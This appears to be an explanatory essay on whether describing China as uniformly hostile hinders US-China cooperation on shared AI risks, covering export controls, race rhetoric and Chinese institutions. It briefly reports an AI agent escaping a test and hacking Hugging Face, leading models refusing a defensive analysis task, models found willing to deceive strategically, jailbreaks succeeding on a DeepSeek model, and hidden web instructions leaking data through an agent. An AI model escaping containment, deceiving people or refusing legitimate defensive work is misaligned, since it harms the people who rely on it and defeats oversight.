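# Whether treating China as uniformly hostile blocks cooperation on shared AI risks

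## The dispute and the shared risks behind it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each sees the other as its main rival. Since 2023 their governments have also talked, on and off, about the dangers AI poses to both countries. Some researchers and officials argue that Americans too often describe China as hostile in everything it does, and that this makes cooperation on those dangers impossible or much harder. Others answer that the rivalry, technology theft and broken promises are real, and that a prudent government would limit cooperation because of them, however people described China.

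Uniformly negative framing means describing a rival state as one actor with one hostile motive, so that everything it does counts as a threat. Harsh criticism of China need not take this form. Someone can accuse Chinese companies of stealing American technology and still believe that Chinese officials fear a runaway AI system as much as American officials do. Chinese writers can also frame the United States as uniformly hostile.

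### Dangers that cross the border

A shared AI risk is a danger from AI that would harm both China and the United States, whichever of them caused it. One such risk is misuse by groups that answer to no government. A criminal gang might use a capable model to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, then shut the grid down. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees this kind of misuse as the clearest opening for early cooperation. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao suggests starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse. The two governments seem to agree. During the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026, they planned a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" away from the most powerful models, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful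 Models*.

American rules for American laboratories cannot remove this danger, because attackers can use models from other countries. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall the copies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, spoke in November 2026 of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese rules likewise cannot protect a hospital in Chengdu from an attacker who uses an American model.

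Loss of human control means that an AI system pursues an objective in ways its developers did not intend and do not stop in time. In July 2026 an AI agent, a program that acts on its own towards a goal, escaped from an isolated test at the American company OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Leading American models had refused the task because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

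Xiao cites this episode to show how much international cooperation matters. That is a generous reading, since Hugging Face could use an openly available model without asking any Chinese official for anything. The episode is better evidence for the narrower point that an agent with internet access can reach computers in other countries, whose owners had no say in how carefully the agent's developer tested it.

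The remaining danger is an accident that armed forces mistake for an attack. One country's AI system for monitoring radar might report a missile launch that never happened, or its AI tool for cyber defence might strike a foreign network by mistake. Xiao points out that the other government could easily take such a failure for a deliberate act, with little time or information to find out otherwise, and might retaliate. One side's precautions help least against this risk, because the harm depends on how the other side interprets what it sees. Distrust adds to the danger, because the more firmly officials expect hostility, the less likely they are to consider that a machine made a mistake.

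Other problems affect both countries but are not shared in this sense. Xiao would include job losses, education and the protection of children in the talks, arguing that the governments could easily show goodwill on them. That may be true, but each government can do most of the work on these problems at home.

### Cooperation, competition and export controls

Cooperation can mean coordination or collaboration, which differ in how much each side reveals to the other. Coordination means acting in parallel towards an agreed goal. For example, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons. Each country could carry out its part with its own people and machines, without opening a laboratory to the other. Collaboration means working on something jointly. Xiao proposes a technical working group in which Chinese and American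 experts would meet regularly and exchange experience as the most advanced models develop. Such a group could produce better tests than either side would devise alone, but it would also show each side some of what the other knows, which is the source of most worries about leaked technology.

In zero-sum competition, whatever one side gains the other loses. If an agreement gains the United States three points, China loses three points and will refuse it. No agreement can benefit both, so the two sides have no reason to cooperate. Some competition over AI is close to zero-sum. A military advantage for one country is roughly a disadvantage for the other, and two companies cannot both win the same customer. Shared risks are different because an accident can do serious harm to both countries and benefit neither.

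The race narrative, in which the US and China are competing for advanced AI and one of them will win for good, blurs that difference. President Donald Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on the technology "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). His administration has also cited the race with China as its reason for rejecting AI companies' calls to slow development, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. If winning settles everything that matters, any precaution that slows development looks like a concession to the rival.

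Much of the practical dispute is about export controls, the US limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Developers need large numbers of chips to train the strongest models, and American companies design the best of these chips. Before 2018 those companies could sell China a wide range of chip products and services. In the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Karen Sutter writes that one purpose of the later controls is to thwart "military-civil fusion", Chinese policies meant to put commercial advances in chips and AI to military use.

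The controls have never been a full embargo. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case for Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). In November Bessent called the H200 Nvidia's second-tier chip and said it was still the most advanced one China could buy.

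The rules also had a gap, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on the same chip in, say, a Malaysian data centre. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that a US rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres with Chinese customers to identify who is using their machines. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, from which US officials think chips are likely to leak. American officials describe these measures as closing a loophole. Xiao describes American restrictions in general as part of a cycle of retaliation that could undermine the dialogue on AI. Both descriptions can be true, which is one reason the dispute is hard to settle.

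### The argument in four premises

People who blame the framing rarely set out their case in full. It has four premises:

1. Much public talk treats China as hostile in everything it does.
2. That picture is wrong in ways that matter.
3. Holding it makes both sides less willing to make offers or to accept them.
4. Some AI risks are beyond the power of one country to manage alone.

Quotations that support the opening premise are easy to find, but a few striking ones cannot establish how much American talk about China is uniformly negative and how much is merely competitive. That requires measurement. Bessent told a New York audience in June 2026 that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. But wanting to stay ahead of a rival is not the same as treating all its actions as hostile,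 and in September he told Curi and Caputo that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China.

The best evidence so far on AI against the view that China is uniformly hostile comes from what each country writes for its own public. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 44 government and company documents from the two countries line by line and recorded which risks each one raised. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They deliberately left out international declarations, so diplomatic politeness does not explain the result. However, the documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, one of the main American texts in the sample. About two thirds of the documents are Chinese. A ministry can also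 write about the dangers of unreliable AI systems without acting on them. The study makes it hard to maintain that Chinese institutions show no concern about AI's dangers, but it cannot establish how much they would give up to reduce them.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is a causal claim. Xiao holds that the main obstacles to progress are more political than technical, and asks both governments to moderate narratives that treat every AI development as a matter of strategic rivalry. But the same passage also asks them to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Those are actions, and a Chinese official might resent them however politely an American counterpart announced them. Hostile language could also be a result of failed talks rather than their cause, for example if the talks fail because one side hacks or cheats the other. Anyone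 who blames the framing has to show that it does damage beyond that done by the conduct it describes.

The final premise is the least controversial, though it is truer of some dangers than others. A government can do a lot on its own against criminals with AI tools, such as by fixing vulnerable software in its hospitals and power stations, but much less about a false alarm in another country's command centre.

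The strong conclusion is that the two countries will not manage their shared risks together as long as the framing of China as uniformly hostile prevails. The weaker conclusion is that this framing makes cooperation harder, so that agreements come later, cover less ground, or require more political courage from whoever signs them. The premises as stated support only the weaker conclusion, because countries that are less willing to cooperate may still do so.

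One good counterexample would refute the strong conclusion that hostile framing blocks all cooperation. Siddiqui and colleagues cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety and security to prevent unintended detonations. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American and Chinese officials were discussing an alert system for AI incidents in September 2026, during a dispute over stolen AI technology. A defender of the strong conclusion could reply that talks require little commitment, or that the Soviet and American officials who cooperated did not themselves believe the worst of each other. A middle position is that hostile framing rules out collaboration but leaves some coordination possible.

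The weak conclusion is harder to test because no single case can refute it. A test requires some estimate of what the two countries would have agreed to in a less hostile climate. Even if the conclusion is true, whether the framing is a mistake depends on the second premise. If China really were hostile in everything, reluctance to deal with it would be good judgement, and the added difficulty of reaching agreements would be worth accepting.

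### The opposing view

People on the other side of this dispute can accept that China is not hostile in everything and that some risks are shared, and still hold that the security concerns are well founded and limit what cooperation is wise. The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, ABC News reported, and American authorities suspect a Singapore-based company of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Safety knowledge that American experts share might also improve Chinese military systems. If nobody can check whether a promise is kept, it restrains only the side that keeps it. On this view, the United States should cooperate where cheating would do it little harm, and keep its lead and its export controls everywhere else.

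Supporters add that strength makes cooperation possible. Bessent said in May that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials have also made a competitive case for safety talks, arguing that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The supporters' position differs from a uniformly negative framing, and the same person can favour both restrictions and joint work.

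In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI development, keeping the chip controls, and cooperating with China. He thought a global slowdown could not work without that cooperation. In response, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook". People who already expect hostility can hear a mixed message as wholly hostile, so Beijing may not respond any better to Americans who choose their words more carefully.

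In September 2026 the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). As of early December, the chip controls remain in force, and the two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

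## What makes a framing of a rival uniformly negative

A speaker who describes China in uniformly negative terms treats the country as a single actor, so that a ministry, a chip smuggler and a graduate student all count as "China". The speaker assumes this actor has one motive, to weaken or dominate the other side, and accepts no conduct as evidence against that assumption. For example, the speaker would call Chinese officials reckless if they refused to discuss AI safety, and would call it stalling if they offered to.

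Each of these habits is common without the others. An oil trader who writes that China wants cheap crude treats the country as one actor without considering it hostile. A historian may believe that the party leadership wants to displace the United States and still expect Chinese epidemiologists to have the same goals as epidemiologists elsewhere.

Refusing to let a rival's conduct change one's view of it is the feature of a uniformly negative framing that matters most for cooperation. Someone who thinks China is hostile, but would reconsider if Chinese officials let foreign inspectors into a data centre, can still respond to a good offer, while someone whom no act could persuade will turn down every offer. This refusal is also the hardest feature to find in a text, because people seldom say that nothing would change their minds. It usually shows only when the rival does something that looks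 friendly and the speaker has to explain it.

An accusation about particular acts, such as extracting capabilities from American models, is not a uniformly negative framing, because investigators could find it false. A claim about one field isn't either, because an analyst who thinks the Chinese army would build weapons with any advanced chips it could get may have no opinion about Chinese hospitals.

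Saying that two states compete doesn't make a framing uniformly negative, since competitors can want the same customers without wishing each other harm. People who believe the race narrative go further and think one side will win for good, so they have reason to fear the other side's success even if it bears them no ill will. Someone can therefore believe in the race without believing that China is hostile in everything, though many people believe both.

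### A dispute over one sentence

In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access". It listed smuggling, buying chips just under the legal performance limit, and investing in the domestic chip industry. Sourbut (2023) objected to this in *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good.

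Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, asked who "China" referred to. Different people had taken the actions attributed to China, for different reasons, and some were American. Nvidia had designed a chip to fall just under the American limit so that it could keep selling to Chinese customers. American and Chinese parties were working together to get around an American rule, so a summary that sets one country against the other misdescribes who was on whose side. Sourbut added that companies care most about their direct competitors' chips, so Google cares more about Microsoft's than Alibaba's.

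He then tried out several meanings for the subject of the sentence:

| What "China" might mean | Sourbut's verdict |
|---|---|
| The government made these efforts | Normal usage, but false |
| The government allowed or encouraged them, because it will probably seize the gains later | A stretch, and the claim about seizure needs its own argument |
| The Chinese economy as a whole made them | Closer to the facts, but an economy doesn't make "efforts" |
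| People and organisations in China made them | Better still |
| Others perceive the government or army as having made them | Makes sense only if the writer says that the subject is perception |

Stephen Clare, one of the commenters, agreed that talk of countries as actors hides a lot of internal debate, and added that the forum's readers fill in the missing detail more easily for "the US" than for "China". But he thought Sourbut was likely wrong to say that nations were plainly not "meaningful players" in AI development. He cited American export controls, which might cripple Chinese AI, and the subsidies of up to $150 billion that Chinese chip companies might receive. He also noted that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, began when Taiwan's government invited its founder to set up a company and provided half the money. Clare was confident that the US government cared a lot about whether Google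 or Alibaba had more chips, whatever Google itself thought. Sourbut replied that he meant something narrower, that governments had made a few large economic interventions but had not directed the work.

Another commenter, Ben Millwood, described what he took to be the ordinary person's instinct, without endorsing it. On this view, American companies share courts, a language and a culture, and the Chinese government seems more willing than the American one to seize or direct private businesses. Sourbut answered that a government that intervenes could just as well impose safety rules.

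The newsletter's staff accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage, naming Nvidia and mentioning smuggled chips separately. Unfortunately, they also cut the mention of investment in China's chip industry, the only item on the list that could fairly be attributed to "the Chinese government."

The original sentence was imprecise, but it wasn't uniformly negative. It treated China as a single actor, but wanting to keep buying chips is not a hostile motive, and a reader could accept the whole sentence and still welcome a Chinese offer to cooperate. Sourbut worried about the effects of such wording. He thought an us-versus-them mindset "tends to foreclose win-win outcomes", but he gave no evidence for this in the post and called most of his remarks weakly held. His rewordings are more useful than his prediction because they show how a writer's grammar can turn a country into one actor before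 the writer has formed any view of its motives.

### The Action Plan and OpenAI's submission

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a central statement of the Trump administration's AI policy. Three senior officials begin its introduction by writing that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". They add that America must win this race, just as it won the space race.

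The plan's introduction presents the race narrative in a pure form, though it never names China. Some of the plan's charges against China are specific, such as the charge that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Its language about "foreign adversaries" is broader, and its section on international bodies proposes countering Chinese influence without suggesting anything the two countries might do together in those bodies. Even so, a reader could accept that whole section and still think China would keep an agreement that served its interests.

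Many people outside the government agreed with the plan's premise. The Hill reported that month that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it.

The opening line may still have done damage. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the narrative, reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but if it is typical, talk of dominance can weaken the Chinese officials and researchers most open to cooperation, even when nobody has called China hostile.

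Four months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had gone further in its proposals to the White House for the plan. It wanted American AI to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", where CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party. This phrase implies that the party itself builds the models that companies such as DeepSeek release, and OpenAI also called DeepSeek "state-controlled".

OpenAI argued in part that Chinese officials could compel DeepSeek to tamper with its models, so nobody should build critical infrastructure on them. This is a limited claim about a threat, and one can accept it without any opinion of DeepSeek's own intentions. But OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud or steal intellectual property, which it took to reflect the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American property rights. The models might also behave this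 way because DeepSeek, a young company, spent little on safety training.

OpenAI's plan for export controls comes close to ruling out any change of mind about China. It sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the middle tier had let controlled chips leak, and OpenAI proposed a transparent process for them to move up by fixing the problem. China was in the bottom tier, for which OpenAI proposed strict controls and no way to move up. But a lobbying document is not a full statement of belief, and OpenAI may have left out a way up only because it thought reform was unlikely.

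The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) argues that OpenAI's description of DeepSeek conflates a model that anyone can download and modify with an app that runs from China. It adds that no major breach of American national security attributed to China has relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. That record doesn't rule out the future compulsion OpenAI feared.

A better example of refusing to let a rival's conduct count as evidence comes from 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propagandists were campaigning to stop Americans building data centres, and that lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into it", Transformer reported. Such a campaign may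 exist, but if all Chinese support for regulation counts as part of it, no Chinese scientist's support can count as sincere.

### Where the race narrative came from

American fears of losing an AI race took hold in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The race narrative soon drew criticism. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the narrative's risks from those of an actual race, and considered whether either might lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that China's goals and the competition for researchers were real. Criticism also came from within the American security establishment, where *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, called the "arms race" story a mistaken view of the risks that created new ones.

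The narrative gained official standing in 2021 through the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission wrote that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. After the commission closed, Schmidt and its director continued the work at a privately funded organisation with the same goals, according to the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), a critique of the industry's influence on policy.

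Technology companies have cited China in arguments against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a photographer captured, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google argued that antitrust bills in the House threatened national security. Twelve former defence officials then signed a letter making a similar argument, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI argued in a 2025 submission that if American companies could not train on copyrighted works while Chinese ones could, "the race for AI is effectively over".

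A claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it, and many believers had reasons other than money. Officials in the Biden administration came to think that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might arrive soon and suddenly. They also feared that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage. If they were right, coming second to an authoritarian government would be irreversible, and even a modest chance of it would justify expensive precautions. Jason Matheny, who helped lay the groundwork for the 2022 chip controls, had earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford. Transformer discloses that its main funder also backed two of the research organisations behind the Biden strategy, so its criticism applies to its own funder too.

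In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) finds that the early writings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest. Werner agrees that the technology is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage, but thinks that publicly describing the contest as a fight for survival makes the danger worse.

People can also profit from a race they sincerely believe in. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then started a hedge fund, which now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Commercial interests are better evidence of what people want done about the race than of whether they believe in it. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America "wins" by sharing its technology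 with the world.

McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, connects the rhetoric to older Western fears of being overrun by China and to the myth of a "clash of civilisations". McInerney argues that presenting the two countries as opposed cultures forecloses more peaceful and cooperative alternatives. A study of rhetoric cannot establish such a strong conclusion without evidence of what governments went on to do. The history does suggest why some people dismiss good conduct, since anyone who thinks hostility belongs to a civilisation will expect it to continue even when a government changes its policy.

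### The Chinese counterpart

A Chinese commentator who believed that Washington raises AI safety only to hold China back would show all three marks, because they would take every American safety proposal as further proof.

The Global Times came near a uniformly negative framing in its response to Amodei's September remarks. But he had defended the chip controls as well as asked for cooperation, so the newspaper had some basis for interpreting his remarks as support for containment. The foreign ministry's charge of fearmongering was narrower because it concerned only Amodei's argument.

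American officials have given their Chinese counterparts some reason to question the purpose of American safety proposals. In 2026, Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard, according to Transformer.

Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, shows that a Chinese critic can fault Washington without portraying the United States in uniformly negative terms. Xiao complains that Washington treats China "exclusively as a strategic rival", and sometimes writes as though everyone in Washington thought alike. But Xiao also describes American experts who share their Chinese counterparts' worries about AI and have kept meeting them in private.

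Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the race narrative encourages policymakers to interpret even precautions as offensive moves. Suppose an American laboratory tests how well its model can break into power grids so that it can block that ability before release. A Chinese official who already expects an attack could see the test as weapons development.

Werner fears that the two framings could reinforce each other. If Chinese leaders believed American warnings that the loser of the AI race would be permanently subjugated, they would have reason to speed up AI development, steal models or even move against Taiwan. Americans who had expected hostility would then see those actions as confirmation. The argument depends on Chinese leaders accepting that AI is a contest with a permanent winner.

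## Whether China acts as a single adversary on AI

Americans who oppose slowing AI development often argue that the United States cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he often hears this reasoning, and that many people around the AI industry defend American strategy just after admitting they are no experts on China. In the argument about slowing down, "China" could mean the Communist Party's leaders, an intelligence ministry or a company in Hangzhou. The case against treating China as uniformly hostile depends on these actors differing in ways that matter for cooperation.

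### Control against speed

Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) finds that Chinese officials, researchers and companies do disagree about the pace of AI, but over different concerns from Americans. Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast to develop powerful models when nobody can fully test or secure them. The main Chinese argument is about control and speed, because officials want the whole economy to adopt AI quickly but worry that its spread will weaken the Party's command of information, data and social order. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt set up after his AI commission closed, so she has no obvious motive to play down the rivalry.

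This is Lee's map of the institutions, in outline:

| Body | Its part in AI | Position in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security | Spies abroad and guards political security at home | Control |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, a Party body | Sets content rules and reviews algorithms | Control |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency | Carries out the "AI+" programme | Speed |
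| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Carries out "AI+" | Speed |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Jointly issued trial rules for ethics reviews of research | Some concern with extreme risks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Wrote a framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities | Concern with extreme risks |
| Companies | Build the models and try not to break content rules | Between control and speed |
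| People's Liberation Army | Pursues "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout warfare | Little sign of wanting restraint |

"AI+" is the State Council's plan for spreading AI through industry, public services and government. Its targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices are above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Local officials also want to build computing centres and AI projects quickly, so that they have something to show for their time in office.

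The camps overlap. The industry ministry's main job is to promote industry, but it also helped issue the rules for labelling AI-generated content. In 2026 CAICT, a research academy under that ministry, invited Chinese companies to register for safety assessments, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the translation newsletter ChinAI.

Two official bodies can also worry about different risks from the same product. In March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (Chinese users nickname OpenClaw "the lobster"), warning that people could use the agent to spread misinformation. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing research group Concordia AI, reported both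 warnings.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out his own view of AI on 13 September 2026 in the Cyberspace Administration's journal. Lee calls the essay an unusually comprehensive public account from China's security apparatus. Chen named six kinds of risk:

1. Hostile forces could use fake video and automated accounts to spread political rumours. A convincing fake of a senior leader might set off unrest.
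2. AI makes it cheaper to find software flaws and attack vital infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies can gather data with AI, and Chinese users leak more by feeding sensitive information to foreign AI products.
4. Some countries restrict access to advanced technology in the name of national security.
5. AI is developing faster than laws and regulators can adapt.
6. Algorithms increasingly determine how accurate military strikes are.

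In discussing cyberattacks, Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen also did not mention China's own offensive cyber operations.

Chen proposed an early-warning monitoring platform, stronger security reviews, faster legislation, and more research on chips and software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). None of these would slow development. Lee thinks Chen sees security as what makes it politically possible for development to continue.

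The essay's six risks do not include an AI system escaping human control. One day after the essay appeared, the Cyberspace Administration published a new version of its AI governance framework, which identifies "loss of control" as a core risk. This difference is only weak evidence that the two agencies disagree. A spy chief writes about spying and subversion because they are his job, and the agencies may have been dividing up the work. The framework is also guidance, not law.

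The essay is evidence against the idea that hostility to the United States explains everything Chinese officials do about AI. Chen is hostile in places, writing of "various hostile forces" and condemning "hegemonism", but his greatest fear is that AI will undermine the Party's rule at home, and an American model is only one of several things that could do so.

### How much safety work there is

The 2026 edition of Concordia AI's yearly report on AI safety in China found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, meaning the dangers of the most capable models, rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The increase was from around 36 papers to 57, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites the increase as a sign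 that Beijing's approach is changing. Concordia identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored about one paper in ten. The field is small but growing fast, though comparing two single months is a rough measure of growth, and developers may ignore the papers.

The laboratory also tests other developers' models. In July 2025 it evaluated 18 large language models in seven areas of extreme risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and warning signs that several would deceive people strategically, according to the Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026).

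Chinese companies have done less, at least in public. Concordia found that only five of ten leading developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year. The American research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models, or 3.6%, that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine of those 31 models had results available by launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The two findings are compatible because Concordia gave a company credit for a single release, while SemiAnalysis counted every model since 2021.

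Companies may test their models without disclosing it. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models for extreme risks without publishing the results. In 2026 it went further and commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and that the two had agreed the fee in advance. DeepSeek made this concession without Washington having to force it.

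Other companies have taken smaller steps. ByteDance has a new safety department, Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and Moonshot has curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

The safeguards have been weak. The Foreign Affairs essay cites American government research in which standard tricks for bypassing safety controls got harmful responses from a 2025 DeepSeek model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American systems. Lee's explanation is that Chinese developers worry less about a model helping someone write malware than about breaking content rules, their main concern, because a politically sensitive answer can threaten their future business.

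### Whether China is racing to general AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the dangers of race rhetoric, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China does not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wrote that most influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably inadequate for reaching it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national goal and might not even want it. The government mainly supported the adoption of AI, to move the economy beyond low-cost exports, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They concluded that the race was between American companies.

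Much of this still holds for the government. The "AI+" targets cover how many people use AI but not how capable it should become. Chen asked for monitoring and chips without proposing a crash programme to build AGI.

It holds less well for Chinese companies. In November 2026 Zhipu said it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both and gives the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

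Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a September blog post that he felt he had to join "the cruel arms race", even though he expected AI to match his skills within a year. He reasoned that if he stopped, other companies' models would end his career anyway. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he also didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI. Many American researchers justify their work in a similar way, with the countries reversed. One engineer's post cannot show how common this attitude is in Chinese laboratories, but it went viral.

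China's restraint may also be partly due to a shortage of chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry building around limits on computing power. A government that cannot get enough chips for an all-out attempt at AGI has good reason to emphasise adoption, whatever it would prefer. If the shortage is the explanation, China's priorities could change as its chip supply improves. The evidence so far doesn't show how much of the restraint comes from preference and how much from the shortage.

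So "China is not racing to AGI" was a fair description of state policy in 2025 and is still more right than wrong about it, but it poorly describes what the leading companies are trying to build. The companies' aims matter more to the risk that an AI system escapes control, since a self-training model could go wrong whether or not the Politburo had asked for it. The prospects of an agreement depend more on the state's aims, because leaders who don't believe that AI has a single permanent winner would give up less by accepting limits on it. Chen called AI a strategic battleground among major powers, but that doesn't imply that one of them will win permanently.

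Some Party writers now take the danger of AI seriously. In mid-November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. AI Safety in China reported that about a year earlier, a major state-affiliated think tank had accepted that AGI might escape control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. The Qiushi essay did not call for slowing AI development, and it may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

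### The case that China is one actor after all

Someone who distrusts China can accept everything above and still argue that the differences between Chinese institutions don't matter, because every institution on Lee's map answers to the same Party leadership. Agencies in Washington quarrel too, and other governments still have to deal with whatever the president decides. On this view, an American negotiator should focus on what the Chinese leadership will order, and that leadership wants a stronger China, tighter control at home and a more capable army.

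Lee finds that the people in China who worry most about extreme risks have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. They also have little independence. EconoTimes reported that Nick Corvino, an essayist for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes independent safety researchers as having "basically no money". Foreign nonprofits cannot easily fund them, because they must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner's bank account. Since 2023, China's Charity Law has stated that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership. A safety researcher who fell out with the authorities would have few other places to work.

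Language can make Chinese and Western positions on AI look closer than they are. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may have in mind a runaway model, a data leak or a joke about Xi Jinping. China Media Project's *how china sees ai safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for AI to stay under "human control".

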